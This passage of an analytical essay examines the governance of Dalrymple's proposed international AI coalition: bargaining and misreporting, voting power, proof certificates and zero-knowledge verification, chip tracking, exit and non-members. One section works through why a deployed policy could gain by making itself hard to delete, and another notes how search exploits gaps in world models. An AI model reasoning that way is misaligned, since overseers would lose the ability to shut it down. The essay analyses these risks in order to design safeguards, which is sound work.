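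If both governments lie, both can lose. Suppose the first reports that B is worth half as much to it as A, and that C is worthless. On those reports, B looks as good as tossing a coin between A and C. But B is actually worth (7, 5) and the coin toss only (6.5, 4.5). The solver could choose the coin toss and correctly label it Pareto-optimal given those reports.

A party can also gain by hiding its aversion to risk. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example in which two parties divide a pie. One party's utility equals its share, x, and the other's equals the square root of its own share, 1 − x. The Nash rule maximises x√(1 − x), which gives the first party two thirds. The second party gets only one third because it is more averse to risk, but it would get half if it pretended to be indifferent to risk. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that in simple problems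 of this kind, each party does best by pretending to be indifferent to risk, whatever the other does.

No rule removes the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more outcomes, people can manipulate any voting rule that doesn't make one voter a dictator. Gibbard and Aanund Hylland later extended the result to lotteries. If a rule always picks the option everyone ranks first, whenever there is one, and no one can gain by lying, then it must pick a dictator at random. This makes Dalrymple's baseline more attractive than it first appears, because a stakeholder that might become dictator has no reason to misstate its favourite policy. But the honest lottery is worth only (6.5, 4.5), and once the solver improves on it by looking for B, stakeholders can again gain by lying.

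Partial remedies exist for narrower decisions. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based procedures for setting numerical limits. Suppose five governments want to cap some risk at one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000, one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The median is one in 10,000. The strictest government can't lower the median by demanding zero, though it could lower an average that way. The median works well for one limit at a time, if each government prefers limits closer to its ideal. The coalition would have to do something closer to choosing what to measure and where to set the limits at the same time, and Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on that problem.

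The architecture would make some lies harder. A government couldn't announce how much it liked each policy, because the solver would calculate that from the government's specification and the world model. To lie, it would have to write a false specification, defend it to reviewers, and risk getting a policy that fits that specification instead of its real preferences. This would deter absurd demands but probably not moderate exaggeration, which looks the same as a sincere preference.

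### Utilities on different scales

Each government measures utility on its own scale, so a 7 for one and a 5 for another doesn't mean that the first is happier. If the second government multiplied all its numbers by three, an equally weighted sum would switch to C. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would give the same answers as before, which is a major advantage for parties that can't agree on a common unit.

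The drawback is that these rules give no extra weight to greater need. Suppose a policy would end famine in one country and make electricity slightly cheaper in another. Under the Nash rule, doubling one country's gain makes up for halving the other's, whichever country loses. Most people would want to protect the food supply first. To do that, the coalition would have to compare the countries' utilities after all, or put a limit on famine into the specifications before bargaining began.

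*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses rankings to avoid comparing stakeholders' utilities. It represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so the set of all policies forms a geometric shape. How highly a stakeholder ranks a policy depends on the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies they like less. The coalition could look for a policy that every stakeholder ranks in their top fifth, instead of dividing utility.

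This unexpectedly lets the modellers make a stakeholder appear more satisfied without changing anything about the world. In a situation with one good action and one bad one, a policy that takes the good action half the time is better than half of all policies. If the modellers split the bad action into two equally bad versions, the same policy becomes better than three quarters of all policies, and the stakeholder appears much more satisfied.

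Choo and colleagues ask for less information. Their algorithm proposes lotteries, and each stakeholder only has to accept or reject them. It eventually finds a lottery that everyone accepts or proves that none exists. With such a proof, the coalition would know to design new policies instead of continuing to haggle. But the number of questions can grow with the square of the number of stakeholders, and the algorithm assumes every answer is truthful. It also stops at the first lottery that everyone accepts, so it doesn't divide the remaining gains fairly.

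### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, Dalrymple said that the architecture would accept differing world models from different stakeholders. This can create agreement where there should be none. Suppose that a policy will hand control of the world's AI defences to whichever government has the stronger AI industry in five years. The winner will gain 10 and the loser will lose 10. Each government is 80% sure that it will win, so each expects

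0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6

Both would prefer this policy to one that guaranteed each of them 5. They agree only because their beliefs contradict each other, and one of them is certain to regret agreeing. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a Pareto-optimal policy has to do for parties with different beliefs. It must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and it must give more priority over time to whichever party's beliefs predict events better:

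new priority ∝ old priority × probability the party gave to what happened

Suppose that two governments start with equal priority, and five events then occur. The first government had given each event a probability of 80%, and the second had given each 40%. The first government's priority is now 2⁵ = 32 times the second's. Both would have accepted this arrangement at the start, since each expected its own forecasts to be right. But a government that had lost nearly all its influence because of a few bad forecasts would probably try to leave, and its citizens would have lost their protection through no fault of their own.

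Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a stricter test in 2014. An agreement counts as an improvement only if there is a single set of beliefs under which every party would gain. The policy on AI defences fails because no forecast can give both governments a better than even chance of winning. Dalrymple's worst-case approach would also reject it if the solver applied the same range of forecasts to both governments. If that range included both 20% and 80%, each government's worst case would be an expected loss of 6. But the solver could still accept the policy if each party judged it only by its own model, so the parties would need to share a range even if they couldn't agree on a forecast.

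Worst-case reasoning also complicates the solver, because worst-case values violate Nash's assumption that the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its outcomes. For example, the policy on AI defences and its mirror image, which gives control to the government with the weaker industry, each have a worst case of −6, but a coin toss between them has an expected value of 0 under every forecast. The solver would therefore have to evaluate each lottery separately instead of averaging the entries in a table, which would make the search slower and the result harder to explain to the parties.

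### The S-process as a model

The 2023 roadmap in the annex to Kolly and Segerie projected that laboratories would make commitments in late 2024 or 2025. By then, Dalrymple wanted to have "fleshed out the bargaining mechanism (a bit like the S-process)". In the October 2024 call, Dalrymple was still asking how to find, in a reasonable number of steps, the policy that implements a bargain. Ammann was still looking for solutions in a 2026 thesis, which added the complication that the solver may have only partial or uncertain information about what people want.

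The S-process, short for "simulation process", is a method that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to recommend grants. As SFF (2023) explains, evaluators called recommenders state how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. An algorithm then allocates money on behalf of each recommender in turn, following that person's priorities. The recommenders see the results, discuss their disagreements and revise their numbers until the final meeting. Funders specify how much to defer to each recommender, and they can still make grants that the process didn't endorse.

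The method generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. In the round that SFF (2025) reports, twelve recommenders worked in three groups. The group concerned with fairness recommended $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, while the other two groups and a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views recommended nothing for it.

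This works for grants because money is divisible and most grants don't harm the recommenders who dislike them. But if one government strongly favours a global AI policy that disables its rival's data centres, the rival can't ignore it and spend its own share on something else. The recommenders also have no outside option. If they refuse to cooperate, the funder keeps the money and can find other advisers, whereas a government that leaves the coalition might build a dangerous AI system. The funder can also overrule a bad result, but the coalition's members have nobody above them who could.

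Dalrymple may have been thinking mainly of the repeated simulations, which would suit the coalition better. Governments could see what their stated preferences led to and correct mistakes before committing themselves, but they could also learn which exaggerations worked. The turn-taking would be more useful for divisible resources, such as computing time or a fund that shares AI profits, where one member's favourite project wouldn't endanger another member.

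## How members check one another and decide to deploy

After the solver picks a policy, the parties read reports on what would happen with and without it, then vote on whether to deploy it. Dalrymple's 2022 post suggests a weighted majority vote, or some other rule that a weighted majority prefers. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted similar go/no-go decisions for releases and publications, presumably because a published model can do harm without anyone formally deploying it.

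### Why the parties vote after the calculation

A vote is still useful after the solver has weighed everyone's interests, because the solver's predictions will contain errors, and the policy with the best score is likely to be one whose errors make it look better than it is. If 100 candidate policies are equally good and the error in each score is random, the highest score will, on average, be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations. A proof certificate doesn't correct this, because it relies on the same world model as the scores. A separate team could reduce the bias by scoring the winning policy again.

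Voters would also need a report on what happens if they wait. Suppose the policy has a 4% chance of failing disastrously, six more months of review would halve that chance, and the risk of catastrophe without the policy is 2% a year. Waiting six months would then add about one percentage point of risk and remove two. Voters who saw only the cases for deploying now and for never deploying would miss the best option.

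Voting can also pool people's judgement. If nine reviewers each have a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right about 90% of the time. But reviewers who read the same reports, drawn from the same world model, tend to make the same mistakes. Members that can afford it should therefore commission their own reports.

Even a perfect calculation by the solver would lack authority, because governments would have agreed to much less by receiving its answer than by voting. A government that voted for a policy can defend it at home, and one that lost the vote has at least taken part under a rule it accepted.

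Dalrymple expected that if one of his hypotheses was false, this would become clear before deployment and make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That depends on voters being willing to reject the system after years of work and lost income, perhaps while an outsider is close to finishing a dangerous one. Engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger the night before it exploded in 1986, and their managers overruled them.

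### Shares of the vote and power to decide

A member's share of the vote can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose the United States has 45% of the votes, China has 40%, and everyone else votes as a bloc with 15%. Under simple majority rule, any two of the three can approve a policy, so the bloc has as much power as the United States. If approval takes two thirds of the votes, the United States and China must both agree, and the bloc's votes never change the result.

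The table measures power with the Banzhaf index, which counts how often each party's vote decides the outcome.

| Party | Share of votes | Power under simple majority | Power under two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% | 33% | 50% |
| China | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 15% | 33% | 0% |

In the early European Economic Community, Luxembourg held one of 17 votes, and the standard qualified majority was 12. Every other country had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's vote could never decide whether a proposal reached 12.

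Dalrymple's clause about preferring another rule matters because the United States and China, with 85% of the votes in the example, could replace simple majority rule with a two-thirds rule and remove everyone else's influence. Smaller members would be wise to settle the voting rule before they join. If votes depended on computing power instead, the United States could approve a policy alone under either rule.

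### Checking another member's certificate

Members would vote partly on evidence that a rival had produced. The 2024 thesis proposes a "global assurance mechanism" through which parties could verify certificates from "each other's AI systems" against internationally agreed norms. Dalrymple wanted the modelling and proof-checking tools to be open-source, partly because a patchwork of proprietary rights would be an obstacle. In his October 2024 call for proposals, he also called this openness critical for justified trust among everyone involved or affected.

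The mechanism works because checking can be much easier than searching. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes trial and error, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory might spend months finding a proof that an American official could check on her own computer. She would have to trust the checking program, but it would be simple enough for experts to verify by hand, and her government could write its own.

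The 2024 thesis also considers certificates that provide weaker evidence, which record one run of a randomised algorithm. A laboratory that chose its own random numbers could rerun the algorithm until an unsafe policy passed. If the policy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each run, about 700 runs would give it an even chance of passing at least once. Dalrymple proposes requiring random numbers from a public source, as in the solver's lotteries. The laboratory could still submit hundreds of slightly different policies, so the other members would need to count its attempts.

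A bug in a shared checker could mislead every member at once. Requiring each proof to pass several independently written checkers would reduce this risk. Somebody would also have to maintain the shared tools and decide which changes to accept. Ammann lists stewardship of these open-source tools as an unsolved question for after ARIA's programme ends in 2027. For the coalition, the question would also be political, because a small change to the checker could let through a certificate that had previously failed.

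### Checking a system without seeing it

The tools would be public, but many of the AI systems would not. Checking a proof about a neural network usually requires access to its weights, which laboratories guard as trade secrets. Members could agree to share the weights of the policy they deploy together, but they would be much less willing to share the weights of the other AI systems they run at home under the coalition's limits.

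Ammann suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might help. These let a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. ARIA funds a team from the University of Birmingham and the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany to work on privacy-preserving safety verification.

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, built a system that does this for one kind of safety property. The owner of a network first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing the weights. Nobody can see inside, and the owner can't swap the contents later. The owner then proves that small changes to a given input x₀ leave the network's answer unchanged:

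for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ < ε, Classification(x) = Classification(x₀)

A hospital could use this method to show that a typo in a patient's symptoms won't change the predicted risk, without exposing weights that might reveal patients' data. The method sets upper and lower linear bounds on each layer's possible values and propagates them through the network. The slow search for good bounds happens outside the proof, which only has to show that they hold. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, generating the proof took five minutes and checking it took ten seconds. Earlier systems could handle only networks about 10,000 times smaller.

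This is rapid progress, but the coalition would need far more. Even if the time grew only in proportion to size, a proof for a network with a trillion parameters would take more than three years on the same equipment. The property also concerns small changes to one input, whereas the coalition cares about what a policy does to the world. The checker must also know the network's architecture, which a company may want to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found the same limitation in ZK-SNARKs, a widely used kind of zero-knowledge proof, and reported that they required an enormous amount of computation as of early 2025.

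### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate is only as reliable as the world model behind it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) says the model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. This is hard partly because people change their behavior in response to AI. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car whose safety record could become misleading if other drivers learned to drive more aggressively around it.

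Errors in the model are also unlikely to stay harmless. A commenter under Dalrymple's 2022 post observed that any system able to find a suitable policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem it has to prove. A powerful search will tend to find whatever gaps the modellers left. Some members may leave gaps on purpose. A government that hopes to exploit a flaw it has discovered in widely used software has a good reason to leave that flaw out of a model its rivals will read.

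Monitoring the system while it runs would catch some of these errors. The 2024 thesis proposes comparing incoming data with the world model and keeping a backup policy with stronger safety guarantees but worse performance. The coalition would have to decide who can trigger the backup. If any member can, each one effectively has a veto over the system's continued operation, but if a majority has to agree, the switch may come too late.

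Members also need to know that the system they certified is the one running. Ammann wants an organisation that receives a proof from another to be able to trust that it pertains to "the system in question". Even an honest member can run the wrong system by mistake. Zhong and colleagues convert a network's numbers to integers because most zero-knowledge proofs can't handle ordinary real-number arithmetic. An operator who then ran the original network would be running something slightly different from what the proof covered. Dalrymple hoped for software that would turn a verified network into a program, with high assurance that the program computed exactly the same function.

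Deliberate substitution is harder to rule out. An operator could attach a proof to each decision showing that the committed weights produced it, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to make such proofs require less computation. Secure chips could also attest to which program they are running, although Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by powerful states.

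Spot checks would take less work. If inspectors checked a random 1% of decisions, a member that substituted its own system in 500 decisions would go undetected only 0.7% of the time, but a member that did so once would go undetected 99% of the time. Because the system acts on the whole world, one decision might be all that member needs.

### Looking for undeclared systems

No certificate can show that a member isn't running a second, unrestricted system somewhere else. To check for such a system, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because the chips have a narrow supply chain and many small data centres may be able to train a model together. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras, and each member would account for how it had used the chips.

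Members would have to account for nearly all of their chip use. A member with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If it can document 98% of them, about 17.5 million remain unexplained. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, a leading open model in 2024, so the unexplained hours would be enough for six such runs. To rule out one run, the member would have to document about 99.7% of its chip-hours, and that percentage would rise as training became more efficient.

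Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could begin immediately, whereas most of the other methods need years of research. They also expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, and they consider many international agreements verifiable if governments are willing enough. Even imperfect detection can deter cheating if it comes early, so the coalition may not need near-certainty. Inspectors might detect a very large training run early enough, but probably not a small one.

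### How long permission lasts

The decades-long time limit in Dalrymple's 2022 post could be compatible with the weekly cycle that Kolly and Segerie describe. The coalition could approve a 20-year mandate divided into about 1,040 weekly terms, with a chance to correct the system before each one.

Frequent renewal votes make a long project fragile. If ending the acute risk period takes 15 years and the coalition votes every week on whether to renew the system, it must pass 780 votes. Even if each vote has a 99.9% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is only 46%. Annual votes with a 95% chance of passing give about the same result. The coalition could leave routine renewals to a small committee and hold a full vote every few years, but the committee would then have most of the practical control.

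The default outcome when members can't agree also matters. In the earlier example, where approval takes two thirds of the votes, either the United States or China can end the system alone if it stops unless members renew it. Both must agree to end it if it continues unless members stop it. The smaller members have no say in either case. A cautious coalition would make stopping the default, but once the others relied on the system, each large member could make a powerful threat to end it.

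The time limit could become hard to keep to. If nobody had found a more lasting solution to alignment by the deadline, members would have to extend the mandate or face the original danger again.

### Stopping early

Before the limit, members could still delete the top-level policy and start again. Kolly and Segerie consider this useful for bugs rather than misalignment, because a misaligned policy might resist deletion.

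Penalising a policy for running past its deadline still leaves it with an incentive to avoid being shut down earlier. Suppose a policy earns its reward steadily over 30 years and would lose all of it if members deleted it at the start. By spending a month making itself hard to delete, it would give up about 0.3% of the reward, so this would be worthwhile whenever the chance of deletion was higher than that. A policy that runs for only a week couldn't spend a month on this, which is a strong argument for short terms. The coalition could also write a ban on resisting shutdown into the specifications, so that the certificate covered it, but the ban would be only as reliable as the world model.

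Deleting the policy wouldn't undo what it had done. If it had built defences around the world, someone would have to run them, and if members had let their own defences lapse, they would be less safe than before they joined. They might keep a system they disliked for these reasons. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on America's GPS, whose civilian signal the United States deliberately degraded until 2000. A coalition member could hardly build a second global AI system to avoid depending on the first.

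Physical control may matter more than the voting rule. The countries that host the data centres could keep the system running after a vote to stop it, or switch it off after a vote to continue. As a partial safeguard, members could encrypt the policy and split the key, so that starting each new term required, say, three of five members to contribute their parts. A host could then not start a new term alone unless it had secretly kept a decrypted copy.

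### Leaving the coalition

Dalrymple never set out how a member could leave the coalition. International agreements usually let members withdraw. A partner can leave the International Space Station program with a year's notice, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Leaving the AI coalition would be stranger than leaving either of these, because the deployed policy would keep acting in the former member's territory. If the policy's task included disabling unlicensed AI data centres, the former member's data centres might become targets. The other members would also worry, because they could not be sure that the former member had deleted its copies of the shared models.

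The distinction between members and stakeholders suggests a compromise. A government that left would lose its vote and its access to new work, but its people would remain stakeholders, and the system would still have to respect the specifications that protected them. People shouldn't lose their protection because their government quarrelled with its partners. The coalition could also require a long notice period, during which inspections continued, so that a member couldn't leave and immediately start a dangerous training run.

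Governments could be more willing to join if they had a workable way to leave. In Dalrymple's game, if a player that joined could notice cheating and leave early enough to get a payoff of 0.15 instead of 0.08, the confidence it needed before joining would fall from 57% to about 46%. But every other member could leave too, which would make their promises less dependable. If leaving were too easy, the coalition could lose more trust than it gained.

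## What the plan asks of non-members

Non-members would include any government that left the coalition and the many governments, companies and populations that had never belonged to it. Under Dalrymple's plan, they must not finish a dangerous AI system before the coalition finishes its own, must live with the coalition's system once it is running, and must accept that members will keep much of the technology to themselves. No text sets these out as terms for non-members. Kolly and Segerie come close to stating the requirement to hold back, and Dalrymple's 2024 thesis describes limits on access for a research programme. Readers have to infer the requirement to live with the system from the job Dalrymple gave it.

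### Holding back

Kolly and Segerie warned that the plan could fail quickly unless all the major laboratories agreed to the pause of a year or more. But a laboratory that stays out has made no commitment, so the coalition can only persuade or pressure it.

The longer the coalition takes to end the acute risk period, the more people it has to restrain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, predicted in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that two years after one actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint pause by the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before somebody else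 caught up. Even in the best case Dalrymple described, ending the acute risk period takes ten years.

Better algorithms would make this harder. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two. The pause would probably slow progress, since many of the best researchers work for companies that would be members. But even if each threefold fall took two years, about 400 chips would be enough after ten years, costing roughly $13 million at 2025 prices. The coalition would then have to restrain thousands of organisations, rather than the few laboratories it started with.

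A non-member that holds back gets protection from a catastrophe that would also kill its own people. Kolly and Segerie think the plan could appeal widely because it deals with deliberate misuse as well as accidents. A government that finds rogue AI far-fetched might still want protection from terrorists who use AI to design weapons. But if the coalition succeeded, that government would get this protection whether or not it had helped.

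### Free-riding

In Dalrymple's game, even a player that rejected the coalition's limits and raced would keep 99% of the winner's value if it lost to a safe design. If the coalition gave such a player nothing, racing against a safe player would be worth 0.475 instead of 0.508, and the confidence a player needed before joining would fall only from 57% to 52%. The effect is small because a safe player has just a 5% chance of beating a mainstream rival, so a racer rarely expects to need what the coalition would give it.

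Countries that cannot race have a different reason to stay out. Their refusal alone doesn't endanger the plan, so they can let others pay for it. That alone would be only modestly unfair, but they could also host AI companies that want to avoid the limits. In Dalrymple's hoped-for case, safe systems earn 16.9% of what unconstrained AI would. A company that moved abroad could therefore make nearly six times as much from its AI, and its new host could tax the profits. If safe systems earned only 5%, the lowest share the thesis would accept, the company could make twenty times as much.

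The texts on the architecture specify no penalty for non-members that don't comply. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple mentions the "imposition" of an architecture like his through regulation or compute governance, meaning control of AI through its hardware. He thought governments could justify this by the architecture's fairness and public benefit as well as its safety. This would help against a reluctant company in a member country. Members would need to restrict chip exports, refuse to buy the company's services, or threaten harsher measures if the company were foreign.

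### Living with the coalition's system

In a comment under his 2022 post, Dalrymple wrote that he would prefer AI systems that people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but feared that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before researchers learned how to make such systems. He therefore wanted a parallel plan for an "anti-AGI defensive TAI", where TAI means transformative AI, powerful enough to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system that defends everyone against AGI must be able to deal with AGI wherever somebody builds it, including in countries that never agreed to the defence.

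The effect on non-members would depend on the method the coalition chose. Swarms of tiny robots would presumably have to operate in non-members' territory. A very persuasive chatbot would have to talk to non-members' citizens, perhaps against their governments' wishes. A country also could not avoid the system's planetary-scale infrastructure by declining to sign an agreement.

Dalrymple's two main protections seem to cover non-members as well as members. They are respect for people's boundaries and a guarantee of at least their previous standard of living. *A list of core AI safety problems* adds that the system might carry out a few limited constructive tasks, such as supplying clean water.

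The promise to respect boundaries conflicts with the system's purpose. Dalrymple thought the architecture probably couldn't treat cancer, because cancer grows inside the body's boundary, and an unsafe AI project inside a non-member country poses the same problem. If the system must not cross national borders, it has to wait until the danger crosses one, and by then it may be too late. If it can cross first, non-members will want to know what evidence would justify this and who would judge that evidence. The coalition could draw the protected boundaries around people instead of states. The system could then disable an empty data centre without violating anyone's boundary, but the government that owned it would still call this an attack.

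Kolly and Segerie mention confining a system to one part of its environment as an ideal. This could let a non-member opt out, since members could keep the system away from the non-member's territory. However, the system could not then stop a dangerous project there, and anyone who wanted to build one would have a reason to go there.

The guarantee about living standards is worth less than it first appears because it is fixed. If AI raises members' incomes by 10% a year for 15 years, those incomes will reach 4.2 times their starting level. A country that started at the same income and received only the guaranteed minimum would then have about a quarter as much as members do. Members would probably also be far stronger, even though the coalition had kept its promise.

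Dalrymple's 99% assumption would rule out such a gap, but it concerns two players who could each have won the race. Uruguay was never in the race, and the model does not determine its share. Members also have less reason to be generous to a country that cannot threaten them, so outsiders would need the near-equal share written into the specifications before deployment.

### No way to object

No text on the plan describes how a non-member could object to a proposed policy. If members counted non-members as stakeholders, non-members' preferences would enter the bargaining, and they might get a vote on deployment. Otherwise, they could learn what the system would do only after the members had decided.

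Dalrymple compares his formal specifications to laws, which he thinks have greatly reduced the bad things people do to one another. The comparison supports clear, written limits, but laws work partly because people can challenge them or the way officials apply them. If the system used a farmer's land in a non-member country for its infrastructure, the farmer would have no court in which to challenge this.

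Existing treaties provide some modest models. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project that could seriously damage a neighbour's environment must notify the neighbour, share an assessment and consider its comments, but the neighbour cannot veto the project. Space law makes countries liable for damage that their satellites cause on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

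The coalition could adopt similar rules by publishing its draft specifications, answering objections from any government, and paying for damage. This would delay deployment by months, which members might resist if a rival was close to finishing an unsafe system. Members would also have to reveal much about what they were building.

### Limited access to the technology

The 2024 thesis combines open-source tools with closed machine-learning work. Dalrymple wanted the organisation that trained the AI systems to have strict confidentiality agreements, rules about staff members' devices, and measures to prevent leaks of model weights and even "most concrete algorithmic ideas". Companies that built products with the tools could keep their own work proprietary.

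The work could help people misuse AI because it was supposed to produce a recipe for AI systems that reliably follow arbitrary specifications, including a dictator's. Nobody can take back such a recipe once it has spread, so Dalrymple wanted the work kept closed "in the first instance". A diverse board would then decide what to release, and its sole mission would be to ensure that AI's benefits to humanity substantially exceed its risks. ARIA later dropped the dedicated machine-learning effort, but a coalition would face the same choice about what to release.

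Under this arrangement, a non-member could use the public tools to model its own power grid and check other people's proofs. To train a powerful system that passed the checks, it would have to repeat the secret research or ask the board for help, which the board could plausibly refuse for political reasons. During the programme, Dalrymple was exploring joint research, particularly with countries exempt from Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets foreign researchers in sensitive fields. The United States, Japan and the EU countries are exempt, but China and India are not.

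The world model is harder to classify because it is both the evidence for the system's safety and a valuable resource for rivals. A reader asked Kolly and Segerie whether others could use openly developed models to train their own more capable agents, or whether regulation would reserve the models for the consortium. Kolly leaned towards keeping them private unless no other group could afford to train an agent inside them. That exception seems unlikely to last if the cost of training falls threefold each year.

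Kolly also guessed that the model would need fine detail in physics and chemistry but could be coarser about politics and economics. If so, the most detailed parts would include those most useful for designing weapons. Keeping those parts secret would make the public proof checker less useful to non-members, who could confirm that a policy satisfied a specification within the model but not that the model resembled the world. A valid certificate would then give them little more assurance than the coalition's word. Members could let a few foreign experts inspect the model at a secure site, as companies sometimes do with source code, though each visitor would increase the risk of a leak.

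Unlike a free-rider, who benefits from the coalition's work without contributing, a thief could use the coalition's research to build a competing system. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that stolen model weights and algorithms make races worse by letting more actors compete at the frontier. A thief who took Dalrymple's methods could also replace the negotiated specifications with its own. The resulting system might be less likely to escape human control than one the thief had built unaided, but it would be a more reliable weapon.

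Tight security is also risky, because a non-member that can see nothing of the coalition's work might assume the worst and attack the data centres before the system is ready. The same MIRI report describes countries slowing AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. For this to work, security has to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough for governments to see how far their rivals have got. Dalrymple's open tools would reassure non-members only slightly, because they would show what the coalition could prove but not what it planned to do.

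### Whether a coalition can act for everyone

People who work on AI safety use the term "pivotal act" for a decisive action that stops anyone from building a catastrophic AI. Andrew Critch, whose work on boundaries Dalrymple drew on, criticised the idea in 2022. He argued that a laboratory planning to use its AI to shut down everyone else's gives the others good reason to distrust it and race against it. He preferred "pivotal processes", in which many institutions share the work. Kolly and Segerie use "pivotal process" for what Dalrymple's system would do.

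Non-members might find the difference hard to see, because the founding members would choose themselves, decide who counted as a stakeholder, and set the rule for authorising deployment. A coalition of the United States and China might be strong enough to carry out the plan, since the two have about 90% of the computing power in the 2025 sample, but it would leave out about 79% of the world's people.

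Defenders of the plan compare it with other ways of ending the acute risk period. One of the two people who wrote the 2023 explanation reviewed the project about two years later and still thought it was the only plan that could produce an AI capable of a true pivotal act. The reviewer thought the plan's added value was that it might do this in a "somewhat ethical/democratic way" compared with other pivotal acts.

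That seems right when the alternative is a single country acting alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and take unilateral control of AI development worldwide, and rates the project's risks of war and lasting bad government as high. A negotiated coalition would give more people a say and could bind itself to protect the rest. The present situation also lacks consent, because AI companies expose everyone to a risk that few people have agreed to. Scher and colleagues think that if superintelligence arrives on the current path, one to ten people will probably control it.

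But governments could stop dangerous AI development without deploying a decisive system. The MIRI report predicts that such a halt would have international legitimacy, and rates the risk that it would lead to lasting bad government as medium. If a halt could last until researchers had solved alignment, Dalrymple's system would be imposed unnecessarily on people who never agreed to it. If cheaper training would soon make any halt fail, those people would need some active defence, and a broad coalition would be a better owner for it than one government. So the dispute over legitimacy depends partly on how long governments could maintain a halt.

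Whether non-members would accept the system also depends on how long it would stay. Dalrymple described it as a stop-gap, but one reviewer of the 2023 explanation read it as a stable end state, because the plan doesn't seem to provide a safe way to automate safety research. A non-member might tolerate a foreign system for a few years but reasonably refuse one with no credible end. Letting any country join later on the founders' terms would weaken the complaint that the group is self-selected, though it wouldn't help people whose own government refused to join.

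### How the 2025 draft agreement treats states that refuse

Scher and colleagues published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, so no member would deploy a system like Dalrymple's. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the signatory states, which the treaty calls Parties. The treaty is much more specific about non-members than any of Dalrymple's texts.

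| | Dalrymple's plan | 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outsiders' AI | Implied | Training above 10²⁴ operations |
| Powerful AI acting on outsiders | Yes | None |
| Sale of AI chips to outsiders | Not stated | Refused by default |
| Benefits promised to outsiders | At least their previous living standard | Protection from superintelligence |
| Penalty for defying the limits | Not stated | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
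| Outsiders' right to object | Not stated | None |

The draft discourages free-riding by restricting non-Parties' access to chips. Only Parties may run AI chips in quantities that could lead to superintelligence, and they do so under inspection. Parties would also need permission to sell a non-Party any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in ordinary smartphones. Companies in non-Party states could still rent monitored chips in a Party's data centre, although Scher and colleagues note that the Parties could ban this too. Joining would require little of a small state, because it could keep using existing AI and the Executive Council's members would pay the regular budget.

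A state outside the coalition would still have to obey some of its rules. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limit without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. That limit is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. A non-Party that trained a similar model could face trade sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or air strikes on its data centres. The draft also allows Parties to spy on non-Parties to look for such projects, and encourages them to help each other do so.

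The plan limits the use of force. A Party that attacks must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. It must minimise harm to civilians where practical, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards, but only Parties can open a dispute. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. A non-Party could complain to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

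A state that leaves the coalition must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, the Parties could still use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

These terms are harsh, but a government could tell from them roughly which conduct would put it in danger. If it stayed below the limit, no foreign AI would manage its affairs. Dalrymple's plan promises outsiders more, which makes it easier to defend as fair but gives them less reason to join. It may look gentler partly because nobody has had to specify what the coalition would do to a state that refused.

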